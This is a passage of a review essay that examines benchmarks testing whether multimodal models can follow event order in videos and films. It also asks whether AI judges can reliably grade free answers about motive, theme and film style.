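*Can you SPLICE it together?* (Ballout, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a benchmark of 3,381 instructional videos on subjects such as cooking and car repair. People divided each video into two to seven steps. A model gets the clips in random order and has to put them back in sequence.

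*Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced TempVS, a benchmark that uses sequences of usually five still images. About 15% of its image-ordering questions use scenes from films, 46% use frames from the cartoons *The Flintstones* and *Pororo*, and the rest use photo albums. In one test, the model reads a story and picks the right order for shuffled images. In another, it sees the images in order and picks the right order for shuffled sentences.

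| Test | Film or television? | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VECTOR, four actions | No | About 0% | GPT-4o, 80.0% | 85.0% |
| VECTOR, eight actions | No | About 0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 59.3% | 80.0% |
| SPLICE, video only | No | 21.1% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 51.1% | 84.9% |
| TempVS, images | Partly | 20% | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, 53.8% | 77.9% |
| TempVS, sentences | Partly | 20% | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, 86.3% | 89.3% |

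VECTOR's more detailed scores suggest that the leading models do worse with eight actions than with four mainly because they fail to recognise some of the actions. Ahn and colleagues instead attribute the drop to trouble with long sequences. With eight actions, GPT-4o named 92.4% of the actions that occurred and got 91.9% of all the actions in the right relative order, so nearly all its errors were in recognition. LLaVA-OneVision did have trouble with order, since it named 79.6% of the actions but got only 57.9% in the right relative order.

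VECTOR's human scores are also imprecise. They are all multiples of five, which suggests that people answered only about 20 questions per task. With 20 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to say where in the sequence an action occurred. With eight actions, it gave the correct position of a single action 46.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% for people. When one action broke a repeating pattern, such as eating ice cream in a sequence that alternates between swimming and eating spaghetti, it gave the correct position at most 22% of the time. These tasks involve counting as well as order, and few film questions are like them.

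### Common sense in SPLICE

SPLICE shows that a model can often put events in order without watching the video. The videos come with captions averaging about five words per step. Gemini 2.0 Flash restored the order of 52.7% of the videos from the captions alone, slightly more than the 51.1% it restored from the clips alone. With both, it reached 69.4%. People scored 83.3% with the captions, no better than without them.

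A caption such as "put on the new tyre" doesn't show when the step happened in a particular video. Putting it in order requires knowing that people take off the old tyre first. Ballout and colleagues found that models did better on everyday tasks than on specialised ones, which fits this explanation.

Some of the videos do require a closer look. In one about karate, the opening and closing salutes look the same, so a viewer has to tell them apart by noticing that the person is sweating or breathing harder in one.

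About 30% of the videos have only two clips, so random guessing gets half of these right, and they account for most of the 21.1% chance accuracy. Four of the paper's authors set the human score, and they removed 219 of the original 3,600 videos because the order was impossible to determine. Counting all of those as failures would still give a human score of about 80%.

### Matching pictures to a story in TempVS

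The image test in TempVS should be easier than SPLICE because the story already gives the order of events, so a model only has to match each picture to its sentence. The wrong options are random orders, which makes the test easier still. With five images, a model that could identify only the first image could rule out most of the wrong options and would choose correctly about 68% of the time.

Yet the best model scored 53.8%. GPT-4o scored 23.0%, close to guessing, and 33.8% when it reasoned step by step. Matching sentences to pictures is only part of the difficulty. Even on stories where the best model had matched every sentence to its picture in a separate test, it chose the right order only 69.7% of the time.

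TempVS also includes true-or-false statements about which of two events came first. The five best models correctly judged 63.8% of the statements with "before" and 59.6% of those with "after". A sentence such as "Fred ate after he drove home" mentions the later event first, much as a film with a flashback shows later events before earlier ones. The models seem to do slightly better when a sentence mentions events in the order they happened.

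Newer models are better at related tasks. *Order Matters* (2026) tests whether models can put the shuffled panels of Chinese memes back in logical order. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75.2% right, GPT-5.5 57.8% and the best open-weight model tested, the small Qwen3.5-9B, 27.4%.

### InfiniBench: order in films and television

*InfiniBench* (Ataallah, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark built entirely from films and television. It has roughly 90,000 questions about 296 films and 923 episodes of six series, and the videos average 53 minutes. Four of its eight question types are largely about the order of story events, a character's actions, locations or a character's outfits.

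For the event questions, GPT-4o extracted the main events in order from a transcript and wrote questions with five options. For the outfit questions, a program found each character's face in the frames, and GPT-4o described the clothes.

The researchers removed questions that three models could all answer from information such as the title and year, then those all three could answer from the subtitles. On the remaining questions, where guessing gives 20%, GPT-4o, one of the three, scored as follows.

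| Order of | Title and similar data | Subtitles | Frames and subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story events | 35.4% | 68.5% | 61.0% |
| A character's actions | 31.9% | 42.2% | 39.9% |
| Locations | 19.9% | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| A character's outfits | 22.2% | 26.5% | 49.7% |

The model did best on story events, and better without the frames than with them. Subtitles run in the same order as the transcript the questions came from, so a model can match each event to a line and see which comes first without knowing how one event led to another.

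Memory and common sense also help models answer, since GPT-4o scored 15 points above chance on story events without being given any of the film. Before the filtering, it scored 56.5% without the film. The outfit questions are a better test of whether a model can follow order in the pictures, although some don't test order because the character wears one outfit throughout.

Other models did worse than GPT-4o on story events. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 50.1% with frames and subtitles, and the eleven open-weight models scored between 19.0% and 37.4%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

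Ataallah and colleagues give flashbacks as one reason to use films, but the event questions don't clearly distinguish the order in which events appear on screen from the order in which they happen in the story. The answers follow screen order if GPT-4o listed events as they came in the transcript, or story order if it moved flashbacks to their place in the story. A model could be marked wrong for using the other order.

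### A test with flashbacks

*NEST* (Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) tests flashbacks separately. Its dataset links events in 1,005 full-length films. A model gets two events and classifies how they are related, for example by time or by cause, or not at all. In the flashback part, the events appear on screen out of chronological order. Scores are F1, as in the tests on facial expressions.

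Five of the seven models scored zero on flashbacks. Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.0% in its 7B version and 28.6% in its 32B version. Asgarov and colleagues conclude that models treat timelines as linear and that flashbacks are harder for them than ordinary time relations.

The figures don't support the comparison well. Several of the models that scored zero on flashbacks also scored close to zero on ordinary time relations. Both versions of Qwen2.5-VL did better on flashbacks than on ordinary relations, where they scored only 4.2% and 10.2%. Models also often answered that two related events were unrelated, which would produce low scores however well they understood the timeline.

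For ordinary relations, the scoring puts "before", "after" and "overlap" into one category. A model can therefore get credit for detecting that two events are related in time even if it gets their order wrong.

### Can training teach models about order?

Developers can train a model by letting it try many answers and having a program reward the correct ones. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) studied whether this training makes models better at using the order of frames. They trained four open-weight models, in some cases on several kinds of data, and tested them with eight frames in order, the same frames shuffled, and no frames.

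The main test had 105 questions about computer-generated scenes of colliding objects, including some about what would have happened without one of the objects. The table shows two models' results before and after training on similar questions.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After | Qwen3-VL-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 37.1% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 35.2% |
| Frames shuffled | 40.0% | 42.9% | 20.0% | 22.9% |
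| No frames | 17.1% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 24.8% |

The larger model improved most when it had no frames, so much of what it learned can't have been about the video. Part of this gain may come from learning to answer in the right format, because both models started below the 25% expected from guessing. With frames in order, the larger model gained 4.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 15.1.

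After training, the smaller model scored 12.4 points higher with the frames in order than with them shuffled (interval 2.7 to 22.0), so it had learned something that depended on order. This was unusual, since 38 of the 41 intervals for the advantage of ordered frames, across all the models and tests, included zero. Order may still have helped in some of those cases, because a typical interval was ten points wide, too wide to rule out a modest effect.

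Training on the artificial scenes also made the larger model worse at real video. Its score fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on questions about everyday events and from 62.1% to 36.9% on a broader set. On one task in that set, about the order in which letters of the alphabet appear in a video, it fell from 85.3% to 11.8%. Adding real videos to the training removed most of the overall drop. None of these tests used whole films, but they show that a model can improve on a benchmark about events in time while getting worse at questions about order elsewhere.

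### Designs that rule out common sense

VECTOR joins unrelated clips, which removes the usual order of events but also the story. A swim followed by a plate of spaghetti, for example, gives no motive to infer. TempVS keeps the story and selects events that are hard to predict from earlier ones. Its sentence-ordering and true-or-false tests also exclude questions that at least two of three language models could answer without the images, though a stronger language model might still be able to answer some of the rest that way.

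Paired claims like those in MF² prevent a model from getting credit for accepting both orders. But if the true claim describes the more likely order, a model can still choose it by common sense, without watching the movie.

Reversing a video is a stronger check than shuffling it, because a reversal can change the right answer. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) tried both on models trained to judge claims about videos. The models' accuracy on the order of events moved towards chance when the frames were shuffled and fell below chance when they were reversed. This is the expected result if the models were relying on what the frames showed, because a claim about order that is true of the original video is false of the reversed one.

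But a film played backwards looks strange, and most of its scenes make no sense. Sadhu and Cooper therefore suggest using the same content in two plausible orders, with a different correct answer for each.

Film-makers could do this by moving a scene. In one version of the film about Marta, Daniel tells her that he has decided to stay, and then she burns the letter. In the other, she burns it before he tells her. Both versions make sense and use the same shots, but only in the second could the letter still have changed his plans when she burned it. A model would get credit only if it answered correctly about both. To test story order as well, the film-makers could add a third version that shows the burning first and then shows Daniel telling her, with the caption "One day earlier". The correct answer would be the same as in the first version, although the scenes would appear on screen in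 the order of the second.

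## Can answers about motive, theme and film style be graded reliably?

Unlike the order of two scenes, a character's motive may be open to dispute. In the invented film, Marta burns the letter to keep Daniel at home. A viewer could also answer that she is afraid of living alone, or that she is punishing him for deciding without her. If the film supports all three answers but the answer key contains only the first, the other two get no marks.

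Multiple choice avoids this problem because a model only has to recognise a good explanation. *LF-VideoQA* points out that a model can sometimes do this by eliminating the other options. Free answers test whether a model can produce an explanation, but grading thousands of them by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model as the judge.

### MovieCORE

*MovieCORE* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about motive, cause and meaning, and treats the subjectivity of "why" questions as a strength. Its 4,930 question-and-answer pairs cover 986 clips, which average about ten minutes. Some of the clips don't tell a story, and two of the paper's sample questions are about how cheetahs live and hunt.

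MiniCPM-v2.6, an open-weight model, was given each clip and answered eight standard questions on topics such as its events, mood and characters. The models that wrote the new questions were not given the clips. GPT-4o drafted up to five questions per clip from MiniCPM-v2.6's answers and some simple existing questions about the clip. Other copies of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reviewed the drafts. One asked for evidence from specific scenes, another suggested questions about hidden motives, and a third combined the comments for GPT-4o to use in revising the questions.

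Seven graduate students checked 150 of the question-answer pairs, or about 3%. On average, they rated the questions 4.5 out of 5 for depth and 3.8 for whether they could be answered from the clip alone. One question is about the cultural references in a parade and what they add to the story. The reference answer is that the parade "likely" has such references in its costumes and floats, which anybody could guess without the clip. The pair got 2 out of 5 for both answerability and relevance, but a senior reviewer kept it.

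Faure and colleagues also measured depth by the complexity of the language. The reference answers score at university level on a readability formula based on sentence and word length. But long words don't make an explanation deep, and these references may lead a judge to prefer answers in the same style.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with the reference and gives it 0 to 5 points each for accuracy, comprehensiveness, depth, evidence and coherence. To get full marks for depth, an answer must be more insightful than the reference. The judge works only from text, so it can't check whether the extra insight is true of the film.

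Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score on MovieCORE, 4.13, followed by GPT-4o with 4.02. The best open-weight model, InternVL2.5, scored 3.62. An older model, InstructBLIP, rose from 0.61 to 2.63 after training on other MovieCORE questions, but some of that gain may come from learning what kind of answer the judge expects. The results include no human score, so it is hard to tell how good an average of 4.13 is.

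One of the paper's experiments suggests that the judge favors well-written answers. Faure and colleagues had three trained video models write several answers to each question. A very small language model then picked the best one without receiving the video.

| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Average of all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 3.25 → 3.71 | 2.38 → 3.25 | 2.63 → 3.29 |
| MA-LMM | 3.42 → 3.76 | 2.50 → 3.30 | 2.79 → 3.35 |
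| HERMES | 3.52 → 3.81 | 2.62 → 3.42 | 2.93 → 3.41 |

Coherence rose by at least 0.80 for every model, and accuracy by at most 0.46. Some of the gain in accuracy may be real, since a plausible answer is more likely to be true than an implausible one. But Faure and colleagues also say the chosen answers give more specific evidence, such as a cheetah distracting a herd of wildebeest while others close in. Neither the model that picked this answer nor the judge had the footage to check it against.

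### How a model judge can err

A judge usually receives the question, a reference answer, the answer to grade and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) summarises earlier findings that an answer's position, length and style can influence judges, and that judges can favour models similar to themselves. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small changes to the instructions, such as listing the possible scores in a different order, also shifted the scores that judges gave.

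A judge can also misread a scene in the same way as the model it is grading. If both take Marta's smile to mean she is happy, the judge will accept "happy" unless the reference answer corrects it. The reference may contain the same mistake if a similar model wrote it. In MovieCORE, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and was also one of the models tested, and a smaller model from the same family graded the results. GPT-4o still came second, so any bias in its favour was too weak to put it first.

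The opposite error is to reject a valid answer because it differs from the reference. *S-EMBER* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, tested its judge for this error with questions that people had answered correctly in two different ways. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, received one answer as the reference and graded the other, along with some wrong answers. It was right more than 85% of the time in every category, and more than 92% of the answers it accepted were correct. The paper calls the judge extremely conservative, which suggests that most of its errors were rejections of correct answers. This problem is probably worse for films, where two good interpretations can differ in substance as well as wording.

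Judges do well when the answer is a plain fact. *Moment-Video* (2026) compared its judge with three people on 764 free answers about brief visible events, and the judge agreed with each of them about 97% of the time. It also identified the correct answers well, with F1 scores of 89–91%. This matters because most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with people fairly often. On free answers about film clips, the scores from CineMME's judge had a correlation of 0.758 with human scores.

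Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence because they can share biases. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that the scores of four judge models from OpenAI and Google correlated at 0.86 to 0.90. It attributed most cases of low agreement to judges matching keywords or being too lenient.

### A judge with the right total and the wrong verdicts

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how the examples in an AI judge's instructions affect its verdicts on video answers. A small open-weight model answered questions about everyday videos. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then decided from text alone whether each answer matched the reference answer. Its instructions included four worked examples, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed only these examples and kept the video answers the same.

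The table shows the results for 200 answers about videos averaging 44 seconds. Two people graded the same answers, and after Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements, 56.5% were accepted.

| Examples with a "yes" verdict | Accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
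| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

When three of the four examples had the answer "yes", the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than people did. On a second collection of videos, the excess was 19.5 points. Using mostly "no" examples did not cause a matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that, within the range they tested, unbalanced examples can inflate a score but not lower it. The evidence is limited because they tested only one mostly "yes" set and one mostly "no" set, and the "yes" set also had a different mix of question types.

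A more serious problem is that the judge disagreed with people on 82 of the 200 answers in the first balanced set. It accepted almost the same share of answers as they did only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. The judge agreed with people 59% of the time, when chance alone would give about 51%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was (0.59 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.17. The two people agreed with each other on 85% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.69.

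A judge like this makes it hard to tell models apart. It accepted 71 of the 113 answers that people considered correct (63%) and 40 of the 87 that they considered wrong (46%). If one model's share of correct answers were ten percentage points higher than another's, and the judge accepted both models' answers at these rates, the better model's score would be only 10 × (0.63 − 0.46), or 1.7 points, higher.

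Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges would probably do better. But many of these questions were simpler than one about why a film character betrays a friend.

### Film style and the director's view

People can check the size of a shot or the movement of a camera, which might make film style seem easier to grade. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?*, Bretti, Mettes and van Noord (2026) tested four small open-weight models on film knowledge, cinematography and critical analysis, and concluded that multimodal LLMs are not movie buffs.

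The knowledge questions are multiple-choice and cover facts such as a film's director, genre and year. On one dataset, InternVL3 got 77.1% right when given text such as the title and cast, 46.7% when given a clip, and 76.0% when given both. A good score on these questions depends largely on what the model learned about films in training.

For cinematography, the models classified short shots by properties such as camera angle, camera movement and shot size, which is how large people appear in the frame. InternVL3 had the best average score among these models, 50.1%, compared with 64.3% for a specialist program trained on the same dataset. Camera movement was the hardest property, with a best score of 31.2%.

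Qwen2.5-VL classified 40% of medium shots correctly and 45% as close-ups. VideoLLaMA3 classified 88% of extreme wide shots as wide shots. Bretti and colleagues note that the line between neighbouring shot sizes can depend on the definition, so some of these errors may come from differing definitions.

The critical analysis task uses 321 film clips in which the director explains the scene. Each model had to describe, as if it were the director, the scene's core message and how the style contributes to it. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the model's statements with a transcript of the director's commentary. By this measure, the models invented 82–90% of what they wrote and left out 92–97% of the director's points.

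These figures probably exaggerate the failure. As in MovieRecapsQA, a true remark about something on screen counts against a model if the reference leaves it out, and directors have little reason to describe what viewers can already see. This may explain why, for Qwen2.5-VL, the judge counted 92.8% of visual descriptions as invented but only 54.0% of summary statements. Directors may also discuss intentions that nobody could infer from the clip. Bretti and colleagues acknowledge that a scene description has no objective gold standard but consider the director's commentary a useful substitute.

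A film scholar also reviewed VideoLLaMA3's analyses of seven other clips as if they were students' assignments. In one clip, a woman on an operating table floats into the air and the surgeons turn into aliens. The model described the blue light and the sterile atmosphere but mentioned neither the floating nor the aliens. For another clip, it correctly noted that the camera angles showed which of two men had more power, but it also praised slow motion that the scene didn't contain.

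One reviewer's assessment of seven clips can't establish how often models make such mistakes. Bretti and colleagues defend using a single expert by arguing that an interpretation's validity comes from the reader's knowledge of the subject rather than from averaging several opinions. That is a reasonable defence of the scholar's view of the power relations, but it isn't needed for the errors about the aliens and the slow motion, which anybody can check against the clip.

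### Motives from a fixed list

Another approach is to limit the possible motives. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 8 human needs, such as safety and belonging, and another of 16 more specific desires. It presents sequences of still images with a written story, some of them derived from films, so it doesn't test film watching. In one story, a woman reaches for her phone at a formal dinner, apparently out of curiosity. A later image shows a family photograph on the screen, which makes loneliness the best explanation.

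A fixed list makes answers easy to grade, but people can still disagree about which motives belong in the answer key. The three trained annotators who wrote the key agreed well (kappas of 0.75 to 0.81). But when three other people voted on the answers, their majority choice matched the key exactly on only 60.7–78.6% of questions, depending on the task. The best model matched the key on 39.2%.

The models' ranking also depends on the grading rule, because some questions have more than one correct motive. Phi-4-multimodal came first when only exact matches counted, while Grok-4.1-Fast came first when partly correct answers earned some credit.

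### Grading one claim at a time

*LF-VideoQA* keeps free answers but breaks the grading into smaller decisions, as MovieRecapsQA does with its atomic facts. A complete answer must include the core claims on a question's list, while it may omit the context claims but must not contradict them. A judge labels each claim as stated, contradicted or omitted. Recall is the share of core claims that the answer states, and precision is

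*P* = claims stated/(claims stated + claims contradicted).

Suppose the core claims about Marta are that Daniel planned to leave, that the letter came from the shipping company and that she wanted him to stay. An answer that states the first and third, and contradicts nothing, has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 1. The combined score, F1, is 0.8.

Judging an answer against each listed claim is simpler than marking the whole answer for depth, and a critic can see where the answer lost marks. But the formula ignores claims that aren't on the list. An invented scene doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts a listed claim, and a valid explanation gets no credit if the list leaves it out. Two people reviewed 150 of the questions and both wanted to keep 83.3% of them, so even these detailed answer keys were open to some doubt.

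### Certainty or interpretation?

One argument for questions with definite answers is that they avoid the bias of a judge. A larger benchmark reduces random error but not this bias. A judge that gives fluent answers too many points will do so on 80,000 questions as well as on 800. Zaranis and colleagues used true and false claims in MF² partly to avoid this problem. Such claims can still test motive when the film makes it clear, as with the grandfather who spills water on purpose in *Suddenly*. Other researchers can repeat the test with the same answer key, and anyone who disputes an answer can check the film.

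The case for testing interpretation is that a test limited to settled questions leaves out much of what people discuss after a film, including many questions about motive and cause. A model can answer many of the settled questions from a line of dialogue. A model that can pick a good explanation from four options may also be unable to write one. Teachers grade essays that have no single correct answer, and the film scholar's comments show that an expert can grade a model's answers in the same way.

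There is currently a stronger case for ranking models on questions with definite answers than on questions of interpretation, because the best evidence that graders are reliable comes from questions of fact. But an interpretation also contains factual claims. Graders can check those first, then decide whether the interpretation is defensible, even if it differs from the reference answer.

Researchers could test a judge in the same way before relying on it. They could collect several viewers' explanations of why Marta burned the letter, and add a fluent one based on a scene that isn't in the film. A good judge would accept all the defensible explanations and reject the invented one. To do this, it would need the film itself or a full account of its scenes.
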